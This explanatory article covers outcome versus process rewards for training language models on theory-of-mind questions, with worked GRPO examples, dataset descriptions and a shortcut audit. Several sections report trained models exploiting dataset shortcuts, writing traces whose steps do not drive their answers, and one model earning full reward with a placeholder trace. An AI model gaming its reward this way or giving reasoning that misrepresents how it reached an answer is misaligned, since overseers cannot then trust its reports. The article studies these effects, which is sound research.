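# Rewarding belief-tracking steps or final answers when training language models in theory of mind

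## What is a belief-tracking step, and what does it mean to reward one?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and knowledge to others and to use them to predict what others will do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this ability. Psychologists have since built many tests of it for children, and researchers have adapted those tests for language models. The model usually reads a short story and answers a question about what one of the characters believes, wants or will do.

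Researchers can also train a model on such questions. Many language models write some text before they answer, and on a question about beliefs they often use this text to go through the story and record who saw what. The reward can depend on the final answer alone or partly on these written steps. These two rewards can differ for the same response, because the answer can be right when the steps are wrong, or the reverse.

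### The false-belief task and the order of a question

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. Its best-known form is the Sally-Anne test, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published two years later. In the version in *Think Twice* (2023), a paper on prompting models to take a character's perspective, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne then moves the ball to a box. The question is where Sally believes the ball is, and the correct answer is the basket, although the ball is in the box. An experimenter can also ask what Sally will do when she comes back for the ball, an action that follows from her belief. If Anne had left the ball alone, both questions would involve a true belief.

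This test depends on Sally's belief being false. If her belief matched reality, someone who ignored Sally and reported where the ball is would also be right. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) uses psychology's term "non-merging" for the requirement that a test distinguish the character's mental state from the respondent's own. A model is given the whole story, including where the ball is, so a good question is one on which the model's information differs from the character's.

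The order of a belief question is the number of nested minds in it. "Where does Sally think the ball is?" is first order, and "Where does Anne think Sally thinks the ball is?" is second order. A question about where the ball really is counts as order zero. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) counts orders the same way and tests models up to the sixth. *HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "higher-order" for the third order and beyond, starting with questions of the form "Where does A3 think A2 thinks A1 thinks the object is?"

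### One story in two versions

Anna and Ben are in a room and both see a key in the drawer. In version 1, Ben leaves. Anna moves the key to the box and leaves too. Clara then comes in and moves the key to the bag. The table shows each character's belief after each event, with the second-order belief in the last column.

| Version 1: event | Key is in | Anna thinks | Ben thinks | Clara thinks | Ben thinks Anna thinks |
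|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben see the key | drawer | drawer | drawer | – | drawer |
| Ben leaves | drawer | drawer | drawer | – | drawer |
| Anna moves the key | box | box | drawer | – | drawer |
| Anna leaves | box | box | drawer | – | drawer |
| Clara comes in and moves the key | bag | box | drawer | bag | drawer |

In version 2 Anna leaves first. Ben moves the key to the box and leaves, and Clara comes in and moves it to the bag as before.

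| Version 2: event | Key is in | Anna thinks | Ben thinks | Clara thinks | Ben thinks Anna thinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and Ben see the key | drawer | drawer | drawer | – | drawer |
| Anna leaves | drawer | drawer | drawer | – | drawer |
| Ben moves the key | box | drawer | box | – | drawer |
| Ben leaves | box | drawer | box | – | drawer |
| Clara comes in and moves the key | bag | drawer | box | bag | drawer |

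The answer to "Where does Ben think Anna thinks the key is?" is "drawer" in both versions, but for different reasons. In version 1, Ben is wrong about what Anna thinks, because she moved the key after he left and thinks it is in the box. Ben's mistake is a second-order false belief, and *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering* (2018) uses the same structure in its hardest task, in which Anne is mistaken about what Sally believes. In version 2, Ben is right about what Anna thinks, but she is wrong about where the key is. In both versions, the answer is where the key was when the first of them left, because that was the last time Anna and Ben were together and saw the same thing.

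Comparing the two versions helps distinguish between ways of arriving at "drawer". A rule that returns the key's location when Ben left gives "drawer" in version 1 but wrongly gives "box" in version 2. On some datasets, however, a shortcut of this kind answers most questions correctly without tracking anyone's beliefs. A rule that always returns the key's starting location passes both versions. Detecting that rule requires another question, such as "Where does Ben think the key is?", whose answer is "drawer" in version 1 and "box" in version 2.

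These answers are certain only under some assumptions. A real person in Ben's place might suspect that Anna would hide the key as soon as he was gone. Every story in the dataset by He and colleagues therefore comes with a list of assumptions. Two of these are that a character witnesses everything in a room until leaving it, and that one character can infer another's mental state only if the two have shared a room or communicated. The tables above use the same assumptions, plus one more, that nobody guesses at moves they did not see. Under these assumptions, the question of what Ben thinks Clara thinks has no answer, because he never meets her.

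Once the conventions are fixed, a program can fill in such a table. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) define a story as a sequence of actions. Each action is a function that takes one state to the next, where a state consists of the positions of things and people, together with everyone's beliefs. An action also has preconditions. For example, Charles can enter the kitchen only if he is not already in it. The table grows fast with the order of the questions. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) presents an explicit belief tracker for several characters and notes that the tracker's memory requirements rise exponentially with the maximum order. With five characters, and no character named twice in a question, the fourth order alone would need 120 columns.

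### Steps, traces and step labels

A model's trace is the text it writes before its final answer. A belief-tracking step is a statement in the trace about what a character saw, knows or believes at some point in the story. A trace for version 1 might include: "Ben last saw the key in the drawer. Anna moved it to the box after Ben had left. Ben did not see this, so he thinks Anna still believes the key is in the drawer." The first and third sentences are belief-tracking steps, and each corresponds to a cell of the table. The second only records what happened to the key, which is ordinary state tracking.

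A step label marks a belief-tracking step as right or wrong. A program, a person or a model can assign the label, and these sources differ in cost and reliability. Labelling is easy for the key story because one can look up the cell.

A step can be correct but irrelevant to the answer. "Anna thinks the key is in the box" is true at the end of version 1, and a program would label it right, but the second-order answer depends on what Ben last saw Anna see, not on what she actually believes. He and colleagues score their models partly by "joint accuracy", which counts a higher-order answer as correct only if the model also answered every lower-order question on the same story correctly. They argue that higher-order reasoning presupposes lower-order reasoning. This is plausible as a claim about skill, but it fails as a claim about the steps of one particular answer in version 1, where a model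 could be wrong about Anna's belief and still reason correctly about what Ben thinks she believes. So anyone who wants to reward steps has to decide whether to reward every true statement or only the statements the answer needs.

### Outcome, format and process rewards

An outcome reward is a training score that depends only on whether the model's final answer is right, whatever its reasoning trace contains. In its simplest form, the reward is 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 otherwise.

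A format reward is a score for putting the trace and the answer in the required tags or fields, whatever they contain. Experimenters usually add it to the outcome reward so that a program can find the answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, gave +1 for the correct format and −1 for an incorrect one, then another +2 if both the format and the answer were correct and −2 otherwise. A well-formed response therefore earned 3 with the right answer and −1 with a wrong one, and a malformed response earned −3. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, gave 1 or 0 for the format plus 1 or 0 for the answer. Neither set-up rewards belief-tracking steps, because the model must write something in the place reserved for reasoning but is not scored on what it writes there.

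A process reward is a score that depends on the content or structure of the trace. It might give a point for each belief-tracking step that agrees with the table, or one point if all of them do. It might also depend on whether the trace goes through the story's events in order. Experiments almost always combine a process reward with an outcome reward and measure what the process reward adds.

All of these rewards are used in reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning uses no score and trains the model to reproduce given outputs, here either the answer alone or a trace with the answer. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers alone, using the same 3,200 examples as for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on full traces is more like a process reward, because someone has to supply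 correct steps.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, puts the two kinds of training into one formula. Write $q$ for the question, $o$ for a response with tokens $o_1, o_2, \dots$ (tokens are the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time), and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. The direction in which training moves the parameters is then

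$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right].$$

In supervised fine-tuning, the responses come from a dataset and every weight $w_t$ is 1, so training raises the probability of every token in each response. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the responses, and the weights depend on the rewards. If a token's weight is negative, training lowers that token's probability.

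### GRPO and four sampled traces

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which both Lu and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well a response can be expected to do. GRPO drops that network and compares responses with each other. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ responses, and a program or a reward model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

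$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. The objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1 to limit how far a single batch can move the model. A further penalty can keep the model close to a reference model, but Zhong and colleagues found it unnecessary and set it to zero. *DeepSeekMath* sampled groups of 64 responses per question, and Lu and colleagues sampled groups of 16.

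Four are enough for an example. Suppose the model answers the second-order question on version 1 four times.

- It writes that Ben left before Anna moved the key and so thinks she still takes it to be in the drawer, and answers "drawer".
- It writes that Anna never saw the key leave the drawer and that Ben knows this, and answers "drawer". The step is false, since Anna moved the key herself.
- It writes the same correct steps as in the first case and then answers "box".
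- It writes that Ben watched Anna put the key in the box, and answers "box".

With an outcome reward, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If correct steps earn one additional point, the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71.

| Response | Outcome reward | Advantage | Outcome reward plus step point | Advantage |
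|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right steps, right answer | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Wrong steps, right answer | 1 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right steps, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong steps, wrong answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Under the outcome reward, training encourages the false story about Anna exactly as much as the correct account, because both end in "drawer". When both end in "box", it discourages them equally. With the step point added, a false trace that leads to the right answer has an advantage of zero, so the reward no longer encourages it but doesn't discourage it either.

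The two mixed cases tie because of the weights. With half a point for right steps, the totals are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the right answer with wrong steps comes out ahead, at about +0.45 against −0.45 for the wrong answer with right steps. With two points for right steps, the order of the mixed cases reverses, and training would encourage responses that reason well and then answer wrongly. No weight is neutral, because any choice sets how many right steps are worth one right answer.

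The advantage compares responses only within a group, so it doesn't change if every reward is increased by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive number. If all four responses are in the correct format, Lu and colleagues' scheme gives rewards of 3, 3, −1 and −1, and Zhong and colleagues' scheme gives 2, 2, 1 and 1, but the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 under both. This is consistent with Zhong and colleagues' remark that the scale of the reward made no significant difference to performance. For the same reason, the format reward has no further effect once the model reliably uses the tags.

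The outcome reward also gives no training signal on questions that the model always gets right. If all four responses answer "drawer", the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 1, and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a tiny constant in the denominator.) An outcome reward therefore cannot correct bad steps on easy questions. If two of those four traces had right steps, adding a point for the steps would give totals of 2, 2, 1 and 1 and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the whole training signal would come from the steps. This is probably the clearest theoretical case for rewarding them.

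Dividing by the standard deviation gives a response an advantage of about +3.9 if it is the only right one in 16, but +1 if it is one of eight right ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions on which the responses vary little in correctness. It reports a proposal to leave the division out, though this gives less weight to hard questions with a few correct answers, which may be the ones worth learning from.

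### Credit for the response and credit for the step

In the example, the step point is added to a total, which is used to compute one advantage for the whole response. Every token gets that advantage, including tokens in steps that had nothing to do with the score, so a point given for one good sentence can reinforce all the others. Many set-ups that add a step score to the total work this way. They reward a response for containing correct steps, but the optimiser gets no information about where in the trace those steps are.

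True step-level credit gives each step its own score. Suppose two traces for version 1 each have two belief-tracking steps, and both begin with "Ben last saw the key in the drawer", which is right. The next step in the first trace is that Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is in the drawer, which is also right. In the second trace, it is that Ben thinks Anna thinks the key is in the box, which is wrong. If the reward is instead the total number of right steps, the traces score 2 and 1, and their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then encourages the opening sentence in the first trace and discourages the same sentence in the second.

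*DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that gives a score at the end of every step and normalises all the step scores in the group together. Here the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each right step gets about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. Under strict step-level credit, each token would take only the normalised score of its own step, so the opening sentence would get +0.58 in both traces and only the mistaken sentence would get a negative score.

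The formula in *DeepSeekMath* is looser than that. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps in the response. The opening sentence therefore gets +1.15 in the good trace and −1.15 in the bad one, which is hardly better than whole-response credit for that sentence. One reason for this design is that an early step may well cause a later error, though it does not in this example. The sum also grows with the number of steps that score above average, so a trace with ten right steps gets more than a trace with two, and a model could be rewarded for restating the obvious. Step-level credit also takes more than a new scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the implementation of GRPO for outcome scores has to be changed for process supervision.

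### A valid trace need not be a faithful one

A trace is valid if its steps are true to the story and follow from one another. The two statements in "Anna moved the key to the box, and therefore Ben thinks she thinks it is in the drawer" are both true in version 1, but the trace is invalid because the second doesn't follow from the first. Lu and colleagues measured something close to validity. They had another model, GPT-4.1, rate traces from 0 to 10 for both logical coherence and factual alignment with the story, then averaged the ratings and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1.

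A trace is faithful if the model's answer depends on its steps. Checking the trace against the story can't establish this, because faithfulness is a claim about the model's computation. Suppose a model has learned the rule that the answer is wherever the key was when Ben left. It may write a perfect account of who saw what in version 1, because that kind of text resembles its training data, and then use the rule to answer "drawer". The trace is valid and the answer is right, but changing the steps would not change the answer.

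A trace can also be invalid but faithful, as when a model wrongly writes that Ben watched Anna put the key in the box and answers "box" because of it. Of the four sampled responses, the one with the right steps and a wrong answer seems most likely to be unfaithful, since the steps apparently didn't lead to "box". The model may instead have slipped at the last moment, and a single response isn't enough to tell which happened.

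A process reward like the one worked through above gives a model credit for valid steps. The calculation doesn't guarantee that the reward will also make the answer depend on those steps, so that has to be tested empirically.

### The datasets

The experiments on these rewards use fairly few datasets, most of them built to test models rather than train them. Three consist of stories in which people move objects from place to place, much like the key story. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, made ToMi, a set of short template stories with first- and second-order questions as well as questions about reality and memory. Their generator tracks every character's beliefs and, according to a supplement, rejects stories until true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories are equally common. Generated answers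 still need checking, since *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* corrects wrong labels on some of ToMi's second-order questions.

Hi-ToM, the dataset of He and colleagues, has five characters per story, up to three chapters, and questions of orders zero to four. Half the stories include deceptive public or private claims about where the object is. Each question has 15 answer choices, so guessing succeeds about 6.7% of the time (*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, 2026). ExploreToM, from Sclar and colleagues, contains first-order, second-order and state-tracking questions. A search procedure selects its stories because a given model does badly on them. The stories can also include secret witnesses and distracted bystanders, so one character can see an event without the others knowing.

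The characters in OpenToM and BigToM have reasons for what they do. *OpenToM* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) contains 696 narratives about characters with personalities and preferences. Each narrative has 23 first- and second-order questions about an object's location, consequences such as whether the object has become harder to reach, and one character's attitude to what another did. BigToM, from *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), has 5,000 first-order items that GPT-4 helped write from 200 templates. Some items test whether a model can infer a belief or an action from what a character perceived, and others test whether it can infer the belief behind an action.

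Two datasets use conversations. FANToM, by Kim and colleagues, has roughly 10,000 questions about 256 conversations that characters leave and rejoin, so some of them miss information the others have. For ToMATO, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play characters in conversation. Before each utterance, the speaker wrote down a private thought that the other model couldn't see. These thoughts supply the answers to 5,400 questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. An answer to these questions is correct if it matches what the role-playing model wrote, rather than a program's table.

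*SimpleToM* (2024) tests whether a model that can infer what a character knows also applies that inference when asked, for instance, what the character will do next.

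## What do models learn when only the final answer is rewarded?

A model trained with an outcome reward can reach the right answer in any way that works, so high accuracy alone doesn't show what it has learned. Lu and colleagues looked at the traces as well as the answers. They trained five models from Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models made by Alibaba. Four have 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters (0.5B to 7B). The fifth, 7B-1M, is a 7B model that accepts inputs of up to a million tokens.

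### Higher accuracy and shorter traces

Of the 3,200 training questions, 2,000 came from the Hi-ToM generator and covered orders zero to three. The other 1,200 came from ExploreToM, excluding its yes/no questions. In that dataset, "yes" is the right answer to 22% of all questions and "no" to only 4%. In preliminary runs, this imbalance made it harder for models to learn correct reasoning. The reward was the sum of the format and answer scores described earlier. Each model produced about 100,000 responses over two passes through the data.

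| Model | Hi-ToM accuracy before training (%) | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on answers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 30.33 | 70.83 | 81.00 |
| 1.5B | 40.67 | 79.17 | 80.50 |
| 3B | 39.17 | 81.17 | 87.00 |
| 7B | 52.17 | 83.33 | 87.33 |
| 7B-1M | 40.67 | 84.50 | 86.50 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 31 to 44 points. Even the 0.5B model ended slightly above GPT-4o (69.00%) and DeepSeek-v3 (70.17%), two far larger models that Lu and colleagues tested without this training. Part of the gain may come from learning how to state an answer, because the untrained models got a different prompt and a program scored every response by matching text. A fifth of the test questions are fourth-order, a type missing from the training data, and a later section covers them.

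Responses from all three models of 3B parameters or less got shorter during training, which Lu and colleagues call "reasoning collapse." The 1.5B model's responses became 88.4% shorter on average while its accuracy rose from 40.67% to 79.17%. The 3B model's responses also kept getting shorter as its reward went up, whereas the two 7B models kept writing at length.

One of their sample questions shows how little was left. Five people are in a room with a tomato in a red envelope. Ella leaves. Mila moves the tomato to a blue bathtub and leaves, and then Benjamin leaves. Gracie moves it to a red bucket and leaves, and William, now alone, puts it back in the envelope. Benjamin later tells Ella privately that the tomato is in the bathtub. The fourth-order question is where Gracie thinks William thinks Benjamin thinks Ella thinks the tomato is. The answer is the red envelope, because Ella left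 before anyone had moved the tomato, and Gracie and William don't know what Benjamin told her.

After training, the 7B-1M model went through the departures in order, with some repetition, and answered correctly. The 3B model wrote three sentences, left Benjamin out of its conclusion, and also answered correctly. The 1.5B model wrote a single sentence about what Gracie thinks Ella thinks, and answered incorrectly. The 0.5B model's whole trace was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. It then gave the right answer, so this response would have earned the full 3 points under the training reward.

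An outcome reward doesn't encourage the model to keep writing a trace it doesn't need. GRPO may even favour short traces, because the formula in the previous section divides by response length. When two responses are both right, each token of the shorter one is reinforced more strongly. A long trace also gives a small model more chances to write something false and then rely on it. Lu and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

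"Collapse" describes the traces' length better than their quality. GPT-4.1 rated the traces for coherence and agreement with the story. The 3B model's ratings rose from 0.42 to 0.60 even as its traces got shorter, and the 7B-1M model's rose from 0.52 to 0.72. These ratings may be too high for the trained models, because GPT-4.1 saw the correct answer along with each trace and could have favored traces that reached it. But better-rated traces don't always come with more accurate answers, since DeepSeek-v3 had the highest-rated traces, at 0.83, and answered only 58.67% of the same questions correctly, compared with 94.50% for the 7B-1M model.

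### Fine-tuning on the answers alone

More surprisingly, fine-tuning on the correct answers alone (last column of the table) beat reinforcement learning at every model size on Hi-ToM and for four of the five models on ExploreToM. With only 800 training questions, the fine-tuned 7B model still reached 81.67% on Hi-ToM.

So these models didn't need to write down anyone's beliefs to answer questions about them. They could in principle still track beliefs internally and write only the result. Lu and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks may be solvable without explicit, human-like reasoning, and they suspect that the story templates contain patterns a model can exploit.

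Fine-tuning on answers reduced the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to nearly zero, while no model lost more than 2.8 points with reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned models' scores probably fell because they had learned to answer at once, which works poorly for arithmetic. If so, it is notable that the same habit did no harm on Hi-ToM.

### An audit for shortcuts

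Zhong and colleagues trained a model on Hi-ToM that answered more than 95% of third- and fourth-order questions correctly but only 89.5% of first- and second-order ones, and its reasoning traces were incoherent. Deeper nesting should make a question harder for anyone who works through the beliefs one at a time. These results led them to suspect that the model had learned a shortcut, and they devised an audit to check datasets for such shortcuts before training.

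The audit begins with a small set of questions and answers, balanced across question types, orders and correct answers. A language model reads them and proposes rules that might give the right answer without any reasoning about minds, such as choosing the last place where someone saw the object, or choosing an option by its length or position. Each rule then becomes a short program, which runs on held-out questions that weren't in the first set. Write $A(h)$ for the accuracy of rule $h$, $K$ for the number of answer choices and $A_{\text{majority}}$ for the accuracy of always giving the commonest answer. The rule counts as a plausible shortcut if

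$$A(h) - \max\{1/K,\; A_{\text{majority}}\} \ge 0.2$$

and if a binomial test puts the chance of such a result by luck below 5%. Zhong and colleagues repeat the procedure three times. On Hi-ToM, where guessing rarely succeeds, a rule needs only about 27% to count, provided that no single answer is much commoner than the rest.

The other half of the audit looks for giveaways in the wording. For a surface feature $Z$ of an answer option, such as its length or the number of words it shares with the story, the audit measures how much $Z$ reveals about $Y$, whether the option is correct. The measure is their mutual information divided by the entropy of $Y$, averaged over the features:

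$$S_{\text{lex}} = \operatorname{mean}_Z \frac{I(Z;Y)}{H(Y)}.$$

The score is 0 if the features give no information about which option is right and 1 if they fully determine it. A dataset fails the audit if $S_{\text{lex}}$ is at least 0.15 or if any of the proposed rules passes the 20-point threshold.

Four of the eight datasets failed: Hi-ToM, ExploreToM, ToMi and FANToM. For the last three, Zhong and colleagues list the most successful rules.

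| Dataset | Rule | Accuracy where the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | Asked for a room, name the only or most prominent room in the story | 98% (58% of the dataset) |
| ExploreToM | Asked for a container, name the last one mentioned | 72% (the other 42%) |
| ToMi | If the question contains "really" or "now", name the last container | 100% |
| ToMi | If it contains "beginning", name the first container | 98% |
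| FANToM | Asked whether someone knows a thing, answer "yes" if the person's name appears in the shortened conversation | 85% |
| FANToM | Given two options for a factual question, reject the one containing "does not provide" | 100% |

These rules don't all show the same fault. The FANToM rules exploit wording that has nothing to do with the conversation, which is a clear flaw. The container rule for ExploreToM works because the last container is often where the object really is, and the character often knows it, so many of those questions don't separate the character's belief from the facts. The ToMi rules are weaker evidence of a flaw, because "Where is the apple really?" is a question about reality, and naming the last container is the correct way to answer it. Zhong and colleagues say that the two rules reach 75% on ToMi as a whole, but the rules' perfect or near-perfect scores come from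 questions that involve no belief.

The audit measures how often a simple rule is right, but it doesn't show whether the rule bypasses the reasoning or correctly summarises it in an easy story. Zhong and colleagues conclude that questions that need only state tracking are especially prone to shortcuts, while questions about intentions are more robust. That difference may partly reflect how easy it is to write a tracking procedure as a short program.

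### Why a simple rule works on Hi-ToM

Zhong and colleagues report that a single rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions overall and 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. The rule is that the answer is where the object was when the outermost agent left. The outermost agent is the first person named in the question, whose thoughts contain everyone else's.

The outermost agent in the key story is Ben, so this is the rule from the previous section that gives the correct answer, "drawer", in version 1 and the wrong answer, "box", in version 2. It fails in version 2 because Anna left before Ben did, and the rule doesn't account for her departure.

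As He and colleagues describe Hi-ToM's generator, five people in a one-chapter story enter a room together and leave one at a time, and a random draw decides whether each of them moves the object before leaving. The generator then picks the people for the question at random, so the outermost agent is no more likely than anyone else in the question to have left first. One would have expected the stories to resemble version 1, with the outermost agent nearly always leaving first.

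For the simplest stories, with one chapter and no deceptive claims, we can calculate how often a rule should succeed, assuming that each person moves the object with probability one half, the first four use new containers, and the last puts the object back where it started, which is the pattern in the sample stories. As in the key story, the correct answer is where the object was when the first of the people named in the question left. The table compares three rules under these assumptions.

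| The answer is where the object was when … | 1st order | 2nd order | 3rd order | 4th order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the outermost agent left | 100% | 68% | 55% | 48% |
| the first person in the story left, whoever the question names | 44% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| the first of the people named in the question left | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The outermost-agent rule should get worse as the order rises, and at fourth order it should fail more often than not. In the tomato story, for example, Gracie is the outermost agent and the tomato was in the red bucket when she left, but the right answer is the red envelope. It is therefore hard to see how the rule as Zhong and colleagues word it could reach 99%. They may have tested a program closer to the last row, which follows whichever named person left first. These figures are calculations about the generator, and longer stories and deceptive claims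 complicate them. The released files could settle this, since *Hi-ToM Dataset* sorts the stories by number of chapters, by whether the characters communicate, and by the order of the question.

Zhong and colleagues' main point still holds despite this problem, because the other two rows also describe shortcuts. The shortcut in the middle row ignores the question altogether. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so it includes the first person to leave four times in five. When it doesn't, there is still an even chance that the second person to leave didn't move the object. A program using this shortcut would therefore be right 90% of the time at fourth order but only 44% of the time at first order, which would explain why their trained model did better on the higher orders.

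The rule in the last row gives the right answer for all of these simple stories and for both versions of the key story. It needs only a list of departures and the object's location at each one, and adding another name to the question hardly makes it harder to apply. It is still a shortcut, because it depends on people entering together and not coming back. If Ben returned before Anna left in version 1 and they both saw the key in the box, he would think she thinks it is in the box, but the rule would still give "drawer" because it goes by the first departure.

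No one has shown that Lu and colleagues' models use any of these rules. The 3B, 7B-1M and 0.5B models all answered "red envelope" in the tomato story. That answer rules out the outermost-agent rule in that case, but it fits the other two rules and genuine belief tracking.

### Training on a dataset that failed the audit

To see how shortcuts affect training, Zhong and colleagues trained 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models on ExploreToM in three ways. They used fine-tuning on answers alone, GRPO with a trace, and GRPO without a trace. With a trace, they rewarded both format and answer. Without one, they prompted the model to answer directly and rewarded only the answer.

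| Accuracy on ExploreToM (%) | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.5 | 62.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with a trace | 93.2 | 94.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without a trace | 95.8 | 96.1 |

All three methods worked about equally well here, though the models that wrote a trace did slightly worse than the others. The larger model had almost no advantage after training. Zhong and colleagues suggest that its extra capacity goes unused because simple rules need little capacity. Fixed rules without any learning already reach 91% on this dataset, which leaves little room for better reasoning to raise the score. On Hi-ToM, which was held out of training, all six trained models did worse than the untrained ones.

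The traces also became less logically consistent, with language-model judges' ratings falling from 4.5 out of 10 before training to 1.0 after it. Their ratings for faithfulness, however, rose from 3.2 to 9.8. Zhong and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that a trace invents nothing that isn't in the story or question. This is part of validity as defined earlier and doesn't measure whether the answer depends on the trace. The model had apparently learned to write a few true statements that don't lead to its answer, which an outcome reward can't discourage as long as the answer is right.

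Zhong and colleagues point out that Lu and colleagues' result fits this pattern, because both datasets Lu and colleagues trained on failed the audit and answer-only fine-tuning performed better. But the two groups disagree on what happens to the traces. Trace ratings rose for Lu and colleagues' 3B and 7B-1M models. Lu and colleagues had removed the yes/no questions from ExploreToM, mixed in Hi-ToM stories and used a different judge, and any of these could explain the difference.

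### Training on the four datasets that passed

OpenToM, ToMATO, and two datasets that combine text with video, MMToM and MuMA-ToM, passed the audit. GRPO with a trace gave the best overall results on these datasets. The table shows the 7B model's accuracy on OpenToM after training on about 2,800 of its questions.

| Accuracy on OpenToM, 7B (%) | First order | Second order | Attitude | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
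| Before training | 50.67 | 45.67 | 36.00 | 46.43 |
| Fine-tuning on answers alone | 95.00 | 77.33 | 65.00 | 83.14 |
| Reinforcement learning without a trace | 92.67 | 79.00 | 36.00 | 78.71 |
| Reinforcement learning with a trace | 95.00 | 87.67 | 76.00 | 89.14 |

Training matters far more here than careful prompting. The perspective-taking method from *Think Twice* reached only 49.71% with the untrained 7B model. Among the trained models, writing a trace made no difference on first-order questions, where answer-only fine-tuning already scored 95%. The trace added about 10 points on second-order questions and 11 on questions about one character's attitude to what another did. This roughly fits the idea that written steps help with questions that take several steps.

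The overall score for reinforcement learning without a trace is somewhat misleading. The method trails answer-only fine-tuning almost entirely because of the attitude questions, where its accuracy stayed at 36%, the same as before training. On the other six categories, it averages 85.8% and answer-only fine-tuning averages 86.2%, while reinforcement learning with a trace averages 91.3%.

The way GRPO works may explain why scores in some categories might not change at all. A model that must answer in a word or two may give the same answer in all eight of its sampled responses, and if that answer is wrong, all eight score zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Writing a trace makes the responses more varied, so one of them is more likely to be right. Fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, since it supplies the correct answer every time. Zhong and colleagues prefer another explanation,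 that the logical turns in such questions are hard to master without writing them out. Both explanations could be true, but only the first implies that the trace is useful mainly during training, as a source of variety.

The ordering is the same for the 3B model, but reinforcement learning without a trace falls much further behind. The model reached 83.00% with a trace, 77.43% with answer-only fine-tuning and 60.14% with reinforcement learning but no trace. Lu and colleagues' 3B model had largely stopped writing a trace. If Zhong and colleagues' model had done the same, its advantage over the version without one would probably be smaller. So the collapse may depend on the data as much as on model size. Trace lengths would test this directly, but Zhong and colleagues don't report them.

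On ToMATO, the dataset of conversations, the differences are much smaller. The 7B model scored 67.50% before training, 90.00% after training with a trace, 87.92% after answer-only fine-tuning and 87.09% after reinforcement learning without a trace. The trace-writing model beat the fine-tuned one by 3.6 points on intentions and 3.3 on desires but only 1.3 on beliefs, and it trailed by 1.2 on emotions.

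On the video datasets, reinforcement learning with a trace scored 83.30% on MMToM and 81.10% on MuMA-ToM, against 74.30% and 75.20% for answer-only fine-tuning. The average gain is 7.45 points, although Zhong and colleagues give it as 10.55 in their discussion, which doesn't match their tabulated accuracies. They report no results for reinforcement learning without a trace on these datasets, so the gain could come from the trace, the training method or both.

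The judges' ratings of the traces' logical consistency fell on ExploreToM but rose from 4.2 to 8.3 on OpenToM and from 5.4 to 8.8 on ToMATO. The same kind of reward was used on all three, and it did not depend on the content of the traces. Where a simple rule couldn't produce the answer, correct steps were probably among the more reliable ways of getting it, so rewarding the answer reinforced them indirectly.

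### How far the explanation goes

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset can pass the audit and still have shortcuts. As a further check, they had GPT-5 reverse the correct answers by making small changes to the stories, such as changing "like" to "dislike". Accuracy on OpenToM fell by 17.14 points for answer-only fine-tuning and by 7.90 points for reinforcement learning with a trace. On ToMATO, it fell by 14.12 and 4.67 points, respectively.

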